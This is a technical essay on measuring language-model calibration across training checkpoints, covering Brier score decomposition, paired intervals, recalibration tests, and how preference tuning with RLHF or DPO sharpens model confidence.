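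Some replies contain no usable probability. With one prompt, the program could read a confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies on a dataset of movie reviews. If the evaluator drops such replies, the score covers only the questions that the model answered. Suppose a later version of checkpoint C refuses every question to which C gave 50%, and still gives 30% to the rest. Its Brier score on the questions it answers is 0.21, apparently better than C's 0.23, although none of its forecasts has improved. If the evaluator enters the base rate of 0.4 for each refusal, the score is 0.235, slightly worse than before. The evaluator should choose a rule like this before seeing the results, and report the share of missing answers for each checkpoint.

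A single reply is also a noisy measurement, since the same checkpoint might write 55% in one run and 70% in the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into variance from the choice of questions and variance from randomness in the replies. More samples per question reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Taking two samples per question instead of one removes a third of the variance and taking four removes half, but no number of samples can remove more than two-thirds, so beyond a handful it's better to add questions.

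Setting the temperature to zero also stops the replies from varying, but Miller advises against it. In a true-or-false version of the example, it makes each question's chance of a correct answer either 0 or 1. The variance between questions, which extra samples cannot reduce, then triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Using a temperature of zero can also change the average score, and it means testing the model at a setting that users may never encounter.

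With several samples, the evaluator can score each forecast and average the scores, or average the forecasts and score the result. Suppose an event happened and two samples gave it 40% and 80%. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, but the average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The gap between these results always equals the variance of the samples. If training only makes a model's samples more alike, the average score improves but the score of the average forecast stays the same, so reporting both lets readers see this.

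Finally, the evaluator should score two constant forecasts on the same questions. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and always forecasting the base rate gives the uncertainty term, which is 0.24 for the 200 questions. A checkpoint that scores worse than 0.25, as A does with 0.33, is less useful at face value than a constant forecast of 0.5. The base rate is a harder standard, and a slightly unfair one, because nobody knows it until the questions resolve.

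### Putting intervals around the differences

Some questions are hard for every checkpoint, so two checkpoints of one model tend to do badly on the same ones. Miller therefore recommends subtracting their scores question by question and computing the standard error from these differences. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two average scores and r is the correlation between the scores, then

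SE² of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂.

For example, A's Brier score on the 200 questions is 0.10 worse than C's. If we treated the two scores as independent, the standard error of this difference would be 0.029. The paired calculation gives 0.022 and a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.14, so the improvement from A to C is clearly more than luck.

The difference between B and C is much harder to establish. C scores 0.01 better than B's constant forecast, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.023. An evaluator with 200 questions therefore can't tell whether C's forecasts contain any information beyond the base rate. They would need about 720 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage this small.

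This formula is enough for a simple average like the Brier score. A paired bootstrap is easier for ECE, AUROC and resolution, which are more complicated functions of the data. The evaluator draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Both checkpoints' forecasts are kept for each question drawn. The evaluator computes the difference between the checkpoints on this new set, then repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

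Both methods assume that the questions are independent, but forecasting questions often aren't. Ten questions about one election may all depend on whether the polls were wrong, so they provide much less evidence than ten unrelated questions. Resampling the election as a whole, with all ten of its questions, accounts for this. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

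*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. It also describes a useful check, comparing two sets of samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so 95% intervals that exclude zero much more than 5% of the time are too narrow.

Comparing more checkpoints also raises the chance of a false positive. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, and even if training changed nothing, we would expect about two of the pairs to show a significant difference at the 5% level. The Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across all pairs, including those that a researcher might leave out of a report.

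### How chance inflates reliability and resolution

The usual estimates of the reliability term and resolution are both too high on average. Bootstrap intervals show how much these estimates vary, but they don't correct this bias.

Take a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose true reliability term is zero. The forecaster gives probability qₖ to nₖ questions in group k, out of N questions in all. By luck, the share that happens, oₖ, differs somewhat from qₖ. The expected squared gap is the variance of a proportion, qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ. The reliability term weights each group's squared gap by nₖ/N, so the group sizes cancel:

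expected estimate = Σ (nₖ/N) × qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ = Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ)/N.

With ten groups at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the sum of qₖ(1 − qₖ) is 1.675. Dividing by 200 questions gives 0.008 for a forecaster with no calibration error. With 50 questions, it would be 0.034.

The same luck spreads the groups' frequencies apart, so estimated resolution is too high by a similar amount, here about 0.007. Suppose a checkpoint gives each of the 200 questions one of ten probabilities at random. Its true resolution is zero, but its estimated resolution is 0.011 on average, slightly more than C's true resolution of 0.01. A checkpoint that gives every question the same probability has an estimated resolution of exactly zero. If training turned the random forecaster into the constant one, the estimate would fall, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model had lost information, when it had none to begin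 with.

The standard correction, which Siegert takes from work by Ferro and Fricker, estimates the inflation from the data and subtracts it. For the reliability term, the amount to subtract is

(1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1),

where the sum covers groups with at least two questions. The correction to resolution is slightly smaller. Siegert tested it by simulation on the invented forecaster who gives 100% to events with a true chance of 55%, using 250 forecasts at a time. Without the correction, both terms were too high by 0.0032 on average. With it, the reliability term was too low by 0.0012 and resolution by 0.0003.

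The correction doesn't remove the random variation, though. In the same simulation, the estimated reliability term had a standard deviation of 0.012, more than a third of its true value of 0.034. Siegert derives formulas that estimate this variation from a single set of forecasts. Intervals of two estimated standard deviations on either side of the estimate contained the true value in 91 to 97 of 100 trials, close to the intended 95. The formulas assume that questions are independent, which Siegert warns may not be true of weather on successive days. They are useful for describing one checkpoint, but the paired bootstrap is better for estimating the difference between two because it accounts for the questions they share.

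ECE has the same upward bias, which is easier to overlook because few papers correct for it. If the perfectly calibrated forecaster above gives each of the ten probabilities to 20 questions, the expected ECE is about 0.07. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 images and 15 bins each time, and consistently estimated a large error. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. So when training removes a model's calibration error, ECE measured on a small test set will understate the improvement.

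Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 75% confidence and gets 65% of them right, and gives the other half with 85% confidence and gets 95% of them right. In a single bin from 70% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the measured error is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from sampling noise, the binned calibration error can't exceed the true error. It also shows that once the bins are fine enough to reveal an error, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

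Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of questions rather than bins of equal width. To choose the number of bins, they propose starting with two and adding more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and Tiulpin, 2023) instead gives an estimator that avoids bins. It estimates the calibration part of any proper score, with a bias that vanishes as the number of questions grows. The evaluator has to choose a method before seeing the results and use it for every checkpoint.

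### The recalibration test

Fitting a correction on some of the questions and scoring it on others helps avoid overly optimistic estimates. This directly tests whether training changed a model's information or only how the model reports it.

Recalibration removes the Brier score's reliability term and leaves Sanders's mixing term. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that every proper score splits the same way if the recalibration is the best possible.

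The evaluator has to estimate the best recalibration. They split the questions at random into two halves, keeping related questions together, and use the same split for every checkpoint. On the first half, they fit a separate map for each checkpoint from its stated probabilities to the observed outcomes. The map must be monotone, so a higher stated probability never becomes a lower recalibrated one. They then apply each map to the second half and compute the Brier score. They swap the halves and repeat, so that every question gets a recalibrated forecast from a map fitted without it, and average the two scores. Repeating the whole procedure with many random splits helps, because a single split might give a good score by chance. The evaluator then compares checkpoints using paired intervals on the recalibrated scores.

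*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) also advises fitting the map on held-out data or by swapping subsets like this, since reusing data can make calibration look too good. The bootstrap can cause the same problem if the evaluator resamples the questions before splitting them, because copies of one question can end up in both halves. It's safer to assign each question to a half before resampling.

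With unlimited data, A and C would both score 0.23 after recalibration, so they differ only in how they report probabilities. D would score 0.15, so it has gained information. B would score 0.24, so it has lost the information in A's forecasts, even though its raw score is much better than A's.

Two recalibrated scores on a few hundred questions will almost never match exactly, so the evaluator needs to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 0.01. If the whole interval for the difference lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the scores match for practical purposes. If it runs from −0.03 to 0.04, the result is inconclusive, and it would be wrong to claim that only the model's reporting changed.

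Matching scores also don't rule out every kind of learning. If a model learned only that bills fail more often than it had predicted, the scores would not show it, because the map makes the same correction for the earlier checkpoint.

Berta and colleagues ran a version of this test on a small image classifier after each pass through its training data. Its calibration error and its sorting error reached their lowest points at different times, and the checkpoint with the best raw score had the lowest value of neither. They explain that once a network separates its training images well, further training makes its predictions very confident. It then becomes overconfident on new images, though it may still be getting better at telling them apart. On image data, choosing the checkpoint by its recalibrated score, then recalibrating it, gave better final scores more consistently than choosing by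 raw score or accuracy. On tabular data, the results were less clear for small or easy datasets. These experiments used classifiers, but the reason to compare recalibrated scores is the same for language models.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, give formal tests of whether two forecasters are equally miscalibrated and whether they discriminate equally well. They compared professionals' forecasts of US inflation with those from a consumer survey. The average scores usually didn't differ significantly, and both groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals discriminated significantly better. Testing discrimination separately can therefore detect a difference in knowledge that is lost in the noise of the total score.

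### Choosing the map

Logistic recalibration works with log-odds, the natural log of p/(1 − p). It multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a slope, adds a constant, and converts the result back to a probability. Recalibrating A this way gives a slope of 0.19 and a constant of −0.42, which turn 90% into 50% and 10% into 30%. A slope below 1 means the forecasts were too extreme. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the evaluator first has to move them to, say, 1% and 99%. Temperature scaling, which Berta and colleagues use for neural networks, fits only the slope. They note that the method needs the added constant when one outcome is more common than the other.

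Isotonic regression assumes only that the map never decreases. The standard method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, can be done by hand. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to ten questions each, and 1, 5, 3 and 8 of the events happened. The observed frequencies are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The second and third are out of order, so the algorithm pools them into one group of 20 questions with a frequency of 8/20 = 0.4. The frequencies are now 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and the algorithm stops because none is lower than the one before it.

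Isotonic regression can correct odd patterns that a logistic curve would miss, but it can also fit noise. Berta and colleagues warn about this, as do Dimitriadis and Puke, who prefer a straight line for that reason. The added error is easy to calculate for a lookup table that gives each stated value its own observed frequency. On new questions, the table's expected Brier score is worse than the ideal by about Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ)/n, where n is the number of questions used to fit it. The same expression inflated the reliability term. For the ten-value forecaster and a fitting half of 100 questions, it comes to 0.017, more than the difference between B and C. Pooling reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The error is much smaller for a checkpoint with two stated values than for one with ten, so a flexible map can make a model look better just for using fewer numbers. With only a few hundred questions,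 the logistic map is therefore the better default, and the isotonic map is a useful check.

AUROC is another check, because it doesn't require fitting a recalibration map. If two checkpoints have clearly different AUROCs, they don't rank the questions equally well, even if their recalibrated scores are similar.

### What a monotone map cannot repair

A map receives only the stated probability, so it can't separate questions that got the same number. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of case. The event happens in 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, but the forecaster always says 50%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and score 0.25. A forecaster who said 90% for the first kind and 10% for the second would score 0.09. No map can recover the 0.16 difference, because it has to replace every 50% with the same number.

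If training merges two values in this way, the recalibrated score gets worse, and the evaluator will record a loss of information. The forecasts have lost that information, but the network may still contain it.

A monotone map also can't reverse the order of forecasts. For Yates's market analyst, whose forecasts are perfectly informative but backwards, the best non-decreasing map replaces every forecast with the overall frequency. After recalibration the analyst appears to know nothing, and the evaluator would learn otherwise only from the original forecasts' AUROC of zero.

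Errors that depend on the topic are more likely in practice. Suppose a model says 70% for many questions about politics, of which 50% resolve YES, and for equally many about sports, of which 90% resolve YES. A single map for all the questions leaves the forecasts at 70%, because 70% of the questions resolve YES overall. Separate maps for the two topics would improve the score on these questions by 0.04. If later training corrects both errors, the test with a single map will show a gain in information. The evaluator could interpret this gain as better reporting within each topic, or as new knowledge about how the topics differ. Fitting a map for each topic can show where the gain came from, but it leaves fewer questions for each fit.

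### Reliability diagrams without chosen bins

Reliability diagrams help to distinguish overconfidence from hedging, but they depend heavily on the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams look very different.

An alternative called CORP plots the frequencies from isotonic regression against the original forecasts. The curve is flat where the algorithm pools several forecasts, and each flat stretch serves as a bin determined by the data. CORP also splits the score into three parts, none of which can be negative. At Niamey, a leading European forecasting system scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate and the 0.234 from a simpler forecast based on past climate. The European system sorted the days better than the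 climate forecast, with a discrimination term (CORP's version of resolution) of 0.044 against 0.032, but its probabilities were much less well calibrated.

CORP fits and scores its map on the same forecasts, so it still overstates discrimination in small samples. It's best to use the diagram to see the direction of the errors and the test on separate halves to judge whether information changed. Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw bands around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. A curve inside the bands gives little reason to conclude that a model is miscalibrated, although the bands are wide with 86 forecasts. Like the other methods, the bands rely on the cases being independent, or at least interchangeable.

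### When training changes the answers

The comparisons so far assume that the outcomes are the same for every checkpoint and that none of them leaked into the training data. When a model rates its own answers, training also changes those answers, and so the outcomes. As in the trivia example, the Brier score can then improve even if the model gets no better at judging which of its answers are right. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% cuts the score's uncertainty term from 0.25 to 0.16.

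The same effect appears when one model answers question sets of different difficulty. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a model trained to solve mathematics problems and state its confidence in each solution. The table gives their results on AIME (a hard competition), MATH500 (problems of mixed difficulty) and GSM8K (school problems). The constant score and skill are calculated from their figures.

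| Question set | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of a constant forecast | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2023–25 | 9.4% | 0.052 | 0.085 | 39% | 0.942 |
| MATH500 | 75.0% | 0.093 | 0.188 | 50% | 0.914 |
| GSM8K | 88.9% | 0.075 | 0.099 | 24% | 0.835 |

The model's best Brier score is on the problems it almost always gets wrong, and its worst is on the set where its confidence removes the largest share of the uncertainty. Ranking the three sets by Brier score therefore gives quite a different order from ranking them by skill score.

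Skill and AUROC account for changes in accuracy, but not for changes in which answers are wrong. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 50 of 100 questions right and gives those answers 80% confidence. Of its 50 wrong answers, it gives 30 a confidence of 10% and 20 a confidence of 80%. Its AUROC is 0.8. Training then corrects the 30 low-confidence answers, and the model now gives all 100 answers 80% confidence. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 because the errors it could identify are gone, not because it has become worse at identifying errors.

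One remedy is to collect an answer to each question, some right and some wrong, and ask every checkpoint for the probability that each answer is correct. The outcomes and the uncertainty term are then the same for all checkpoints, and the paired intervals and the recalibration test work as they do for events in the world. Pavlenko and colleagues used a similar method to measure how a model's stated confidence varies when the solution is held fixed. They took solutions to 100 problems and had the model state its confidence in each one 32 times.

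But judging a supplied answer is a different task from judging one's own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output than when it comes from a user. If training widens this gap, confidence in the supplied answers may stay steady while confidence in the model's own answers rises. Presenting the supplied answer as the model's earlier reply might help, but it may be an answer that a later checkpoint would be unlikely to write.

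The source of the answers also affects the comparison. If they all come from the early checkpoint, the wrong ones are mistakes that this checkpoint is likely to rate too highly, which puts it at a disadvantage. A mixture of answers from several checkpoints, or from an unrelated model, is fairer. A checkpoint that has learned more mathematics will also be better at spotting wrong solutions because it can solve the problems. Its better ratings then reflect real knowledge of mathematics rather than knowledge of its own limits.

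To study a model's confidence in its own answers, the evaluator can instead compare two checkpoints only on questions where both give the same answer. Each checkpoint then rates its own answer, and the outcomes are identical. These questions aren't typical, because they exclude those whose answers changed during training, and the unchanged answers are probably right more often than the rest. A fall in stated confidence on them is still informative, because neither the answer nor its correctness has changed.

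## Overconfidence after preference tuning: distorted reporting or lost knowledge

The best-known evidence that preference tuning can damage calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and measured the model's confidence by the token probabilities of the answer letters A to D. The ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. Developers rarely publish such figures for newer models, and papers in 2026 still cite GPT-4's.

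The two figures are smaller than the usual method would give, because OpenAI included the probabilities of all four options, not only the model's top choice. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its top answer and splits the remaining 5% evenly, and the top answer is right 80% of the time. The gap is 15 points for the top answer but only 5 points for each of the others, so the average over all four is 7.5 points. An ECE of 0.074 could mean that the model's confidence in its chosen answers was about 15 points too high.

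GPT-4's exam results barely changed after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability. But accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first, so a model can keep all its answers and still lose the ability to tell which of them are likely to be wrong. The similar averages and the worse calibration therefore do not show that GPT-4 knew as much as before and only reported its confidence badly.

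Some individual scores also changed, although the average stayed steady. The microeconomics score fell from 27 of 30 to 23, and the score in a chemistry olympiad rose from 31 of 60 to 38. Chance probably explains part of these changes. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy was much higher after RLHF, so post-training changed some of the model's answers.

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had found that a similar loss of calibration was easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) showed that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. A model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated. They then raised the temperature to 2.5, which divides the differences between the options' log probabilities by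 2.5. On a two-option question, this turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. This single change largely fixed the model's calibration curves on three different evaluations.

If a single temperature corrects the model's calibration on three evaluations, the distortion must have been similar in all of them, as we would expect if tuning had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence. But Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

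### Two explanations with similar calibration errors

A repaired calibration curve doesn't prove that the information survived. Suppose a base model gives half of its answers 90% confidence and half 60%, and is right 90% and 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 75% and its calibration is perfect. Tuning could change its confidence in either of two ways, while leaving every answer the same:

| Model | Confidence | Share correct | ECE | AUROC | Brier score after ideal recalibration |
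|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% and 60% | 90% and 60% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| Rescaled | 99.6% and 73% | 90% and 60% | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| Scrambled | 99.6% and 73% | 75% and 75% | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.188 |

The rescaled model applies a temperature of 0.4 to the base model's probabilities, and a temperature of 2.5 exactly reverses the change. The scrambled model uses the same two probabilities but assigns them at random. The two models have the same accuracy and nearly the same ECE, and a lookup table would bring the ECE of both to zero. An evaluator can distinguish them only by AUROC or the recalibration test.

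AUROC and the recalibrated score should stay about the same if tuning only rescales confidence, and get worse if it destroys information. They can also improve, because human raters sometimes have information the model lacks.

### Why preference tuning sharpens probabilities

The mathematics of RLHF explains why overconfidence is likely. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a response y, and π(y) the probability after tuning. The reward model gives the response a reward r(y), and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximize

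Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. To find the best π, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π\*(y)].

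The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So the optimum is π\*, the starting distribution multiplied by exp(r/β). DPO has the same optimum.

For any two responses y and y′, the formula means that

log[π\*(y)/π\*(y′)] = log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)]/β.

Tuning adds the difference in reward between two responses, divided by β, to the log-odds that the model chooses one over the other. Since β is small, slight differences in reward change the odds a lot. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. They also show the effect when raters disagree. In the usual model of preferences, the difference in reward equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If 80% of raters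 prefer y, the odds are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the model's starting odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. A model that began with no preference would then choose y 99.9999% of the time.

Preference tuning acts exactly like a lower temperature if the reward r(y) equals c log π_ref(y) plus a constant, where c > 0 and π_ref(y) is the probability the starting model gave response y. In that case, π\* is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + c/β. If β is 0.1 and c is 0.15, the power is 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 would undo the change. Even weak preferences among raters can have this effect. When the starting model gives one answer nine times the probability of another, a c of 0.15 means that 58% of raters prefer the more probable answer.

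Preference tuning doesn't reward the model for matching its probabilities to how often its answers are true. Unlike the logarithmic score used in pretraining, the preference objective rewards choosing responses that raters like, and only its penalty term keeps the model from always choosing the response with the highest reward.

Slocum and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the objective. The KL penalty keeps responses likely under the starting model and also keeps the new distribution spread out. They gave the second effect its own weight, α. The new optimum is the ordinary one raised to the power β/α, so α/β works like a temperature on whole responses. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and measured the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU and TruthfulQA. The model trained with ordinary DPO was clearly worse calibrated than the supervised model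 it started from. As they raised α/β above 1, calibration soon became better than the starting model's, with accuracy similar to that of DPO.

This is good evidence that the objective causes much of the overconfidence. It doesn't show that the tuned model still ranks its answers as well as the starting model did, because Slocum and colleagues report accuracy, ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC. They also point out that sharpening can help when disagreement among raters is mostly noise, because exaggerating the majority's view then works like taking a vote. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of the datasets they used. Sharpening also reduces the variety of a model's answers, which a later section covers.

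### When the ranking survives

A positive temperature doesn't change the ranking of the options within a question, so it can't change the model's top answer. Whether tuning behaves like a temperature depends on how the reward varies.

In the simplest case for two-option questions, the reward always favors the model's top answer by the same amount. The top answer's log-odds then rise equally on every question, so the questions keep their order and AUROC doesn't change. The order and AUROC also stay the same if the reward follows the starting model's own log probabilities, as in the example with c.

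Rewards that vary for other reasons can change how the questions rank by confidence. Suppose the starting model has 90% confidence in its answer to one question and 60% in its answer to another. Raters are evenly split between the first answer and its alternative, but 55% prefer the second answer to its alternative, perhaps because it reads better. With β at 0.1, confidence in the first answer stays at 90% and confidence in the second rises to 92%. Such small differences in preference will tend to lower AUROC if they have nothing to do with which answers are right, but may raise it if raters can recognize correct answers.

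Raters' preferences can also change which answer the model ranks first. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30%, and 55% of raters prefer the wrong one. After tuning, the right answer has a probability of 24%. Adjusting the temperature can't reverse this, because it doesn't change which answer ranks first. Under this formula the knowledge isn't erased, since someone who knew the reward could subtract its effect from the new log-odds and recover the original ones, but an evaluator usually sees only the final probabilities.

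When questions have more than two options, a change of temperature alone can reorder them by confidence, even though it loses no information. Take one question with probabilities of 52%, 48% and 0%, and another with 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. At a temperature of 0.4, the top probabilities become 55% and 63%, so the second question now has the more confident answer. AUROC can therefore change somewhat even if tuning only rescaled the probabilities. The evaluator should first fit a temperature to the full set of option probabilities, and then compare AUROC.

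These results describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. They also describe whole responses. When the response is a single letter, the formula applies directly to that letter's token probability. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the letter's probability depends on that text, and the formula applies much less directly.

### Stated confidence and the reward model

Damage to token probabilities need not affect the confidence a model states when asked. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues compared the two measures in RLHF models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On three sets of factual questions, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models gave to their answers, often with about half the ECE. A tuned model that can still state a sensible confidence level must have kept some of the relevant information.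 But they compared two ways of reading confidence from the same tuned model, so their result can't show how much information the model had before tuning.

Stated confidence isn't always better calibrated than token probabilities, either. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on MMLU and found an ECE of 13.2% for its stated confidence, against 10.8% for its token probabilities.

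RLHF can distort stated confidence directly, because the reward model scores the confidence number as part of the response. For example, a reward model might score a response 0.2 higher when it ends in "Confidence: 9" than when it ends in "Confidence: 6". If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, tuning would then multiply the odds of writing 9 rather than 6 by about seven.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models do have such a preference. They took pairs of responses, one better than the other, from a benchmark for reward models and added random confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 10. Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently preferred the one with a score of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3, whether the response was good or bad. When the bad response had the high score and the good response the low one,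 the models preferred the bad response much more often than they did without scores.

Leng and colleagues also measured accuracy, ECE and AUROC before and after PPO, which can help distinguish rescaling from lost information. The table gives their results when two models reasoned before answering questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), SciQ (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The model before PPO is the supervised checkpoint.

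| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 55% → 74% | 0.437 → 0.257 | 0.514 → 0.523 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 86% → 88% | 0.094 → 0.086 | 0.650 → 0.676 |
| Llama3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 71% → 74% | 0.193 → 0.177 | 0.616 → 0.629 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 58% → 58% | 0.412 → 0.415 | 0.528 → 0.523 |
| Mistral-7B, SciQ | 87% → 88% | 0.112 → 0.113 | 0.624 → 0.579 |
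| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 75% → 77% | 0.191 → 0.187 | 0.621 → 0.624 |

The results on these three datasets are more mixed than Leng and colleagues' conclusion that PPO raises ECE and lowers AUROC. Across twelve comparisons, including tests in which the models answered without reasoning, ECE and AUROC each got worse in six and better in six. The average change in AUROC was less than 0.001, and nine of the twelve changes were smaller than 0.03. This fits the view that ordinary PPO destroys little of the information in stated confidence, but the support is weak because the supervised models' stated confidence had so little information to lose. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, not far above the 0.5 that a model would get by stating the same confidence every time.

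The largest improvement in the table, for Llama on GSM8K, is also misleading. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, Llama's average confidence rose from 98.5% before PPO to 99.6% after, so its ECE fell only because it got many more problems right.

Ordinary PPO in this experiment used no prompts that asked for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues also tested a version that added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same biased reward model. AUROC was lower than under ordinary PPO in eleven of the twelve comparisons. For Llama's direct answers on SciQ, it fell from 0.65 to 0.50 although accuracy stayed near 90%, so the stated confidence no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, much as in the scrambled model.

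Leng and colleagues suspect that the repeated wording of the added prompts caused much of the damage. But they also trained a version with the same prompts and a corrected reward model, which had been trained to reward high scores on good responses and low scores on bad ones. On the same SciQ test, this version had an AUROC of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.03, compared with an ECE of 0.10 for the version trained with the biased reward model. So the reward model's bias also contributed to the damage, and developers can reduce that bias without collecting new correct answers.

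### Comparing tuned models with their base models

Recent work has tried to use the base model to correct the tuned model's overconfidence. Choosing a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, but one method, DACA, doesn't need them. It chooses the temperature that makes the tuned model's probabilities match the base model's, using only questions on which both models choose the same option. When they disagree, the base model gives the tuned model's answer a low probability, so matching it would make the tuned model underconfident.

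Luo and colleagues extended this method to questions on which the base and tuned models disagree. To see roughly how an answer develops, they applied the output layer to the network's internal state after each layer. When the models agreed, their distributions stayed similar through most of the network, and the tuned model ended up more confident, which Luo and colleagues call "confidence drift". When the models disagreed, their distributions split sharply at some middle layer ("process drift"). Their method, Dual-Align, also matches how steadily the two models settle on an answer after the split. It still produces a single temperature, so it can't change the tuned model's answers.

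| Method for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 10.8% |
| Matching the base model on all questions | 10.3% |
| DACA, matching only where the answers agree | 7.8% |
| Dual-Align | 2.9% |
| Temperature fitted to correct answers | 1.5% |

In the last row, a single temperature again removes most of the calibration error, which supports what Kadavath and colleagues found with a much earlier model. It doesn't always work as well, since a temperature fitted to correct answers still left an ECE of 5.2% for a tuned Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

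Rescaling would also produce confidence drift, since confidence rises while the answers stay the same. Some of the rise may still be justified, because agreement between two models is evidence that an answer is right, and the base model's probability doesn't account for that agreement. Process drift is harder to interpret. If two models end with different answers, their distributions must diverge somewhere, and the divergence alone can't show whether tuning replaced a right answer with a wrong one or the reverse.

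*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives less reason for optimism about repair. It found significant overconfidence in a Llama model after DPO and reduced it with further fine-tuning. But it argues that models enter a "non-calibratable regime" when developers fine-tune them further for better performance, so it adds a penalty on calibration error to the training objective. The paper isn't necessarily claiming that these models lose knowledge. Even a stock reply can be well calibrated, so the repair should be judged by how much discrimination or accuracy the model would lose.

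The wording of the prompt complicates all comparisons between base and tuned models. A base model continues text and often needs a few worked examples before it answers in the right form, while a tuned model is trained to respond to instructions. Kadavath and colleagues found that such examples improved their base models' calibration. Calibration became much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even their largest model chose too rarely. Using a single prompt could therefore make either model look better calibrated, much as one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's prompts made their models look far less accurate.

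Sensitivity to option order doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence, at least in Llama. When Luo and colleagues reordered the answer choices to reduce bias, the ECE rose from 10.8% to 12.6%. An evaluator should still test both models with several wordings and report AUROC for each. If the wording changes which model scores higher, the difference is poor evidence that tuning destroyed knowledge.

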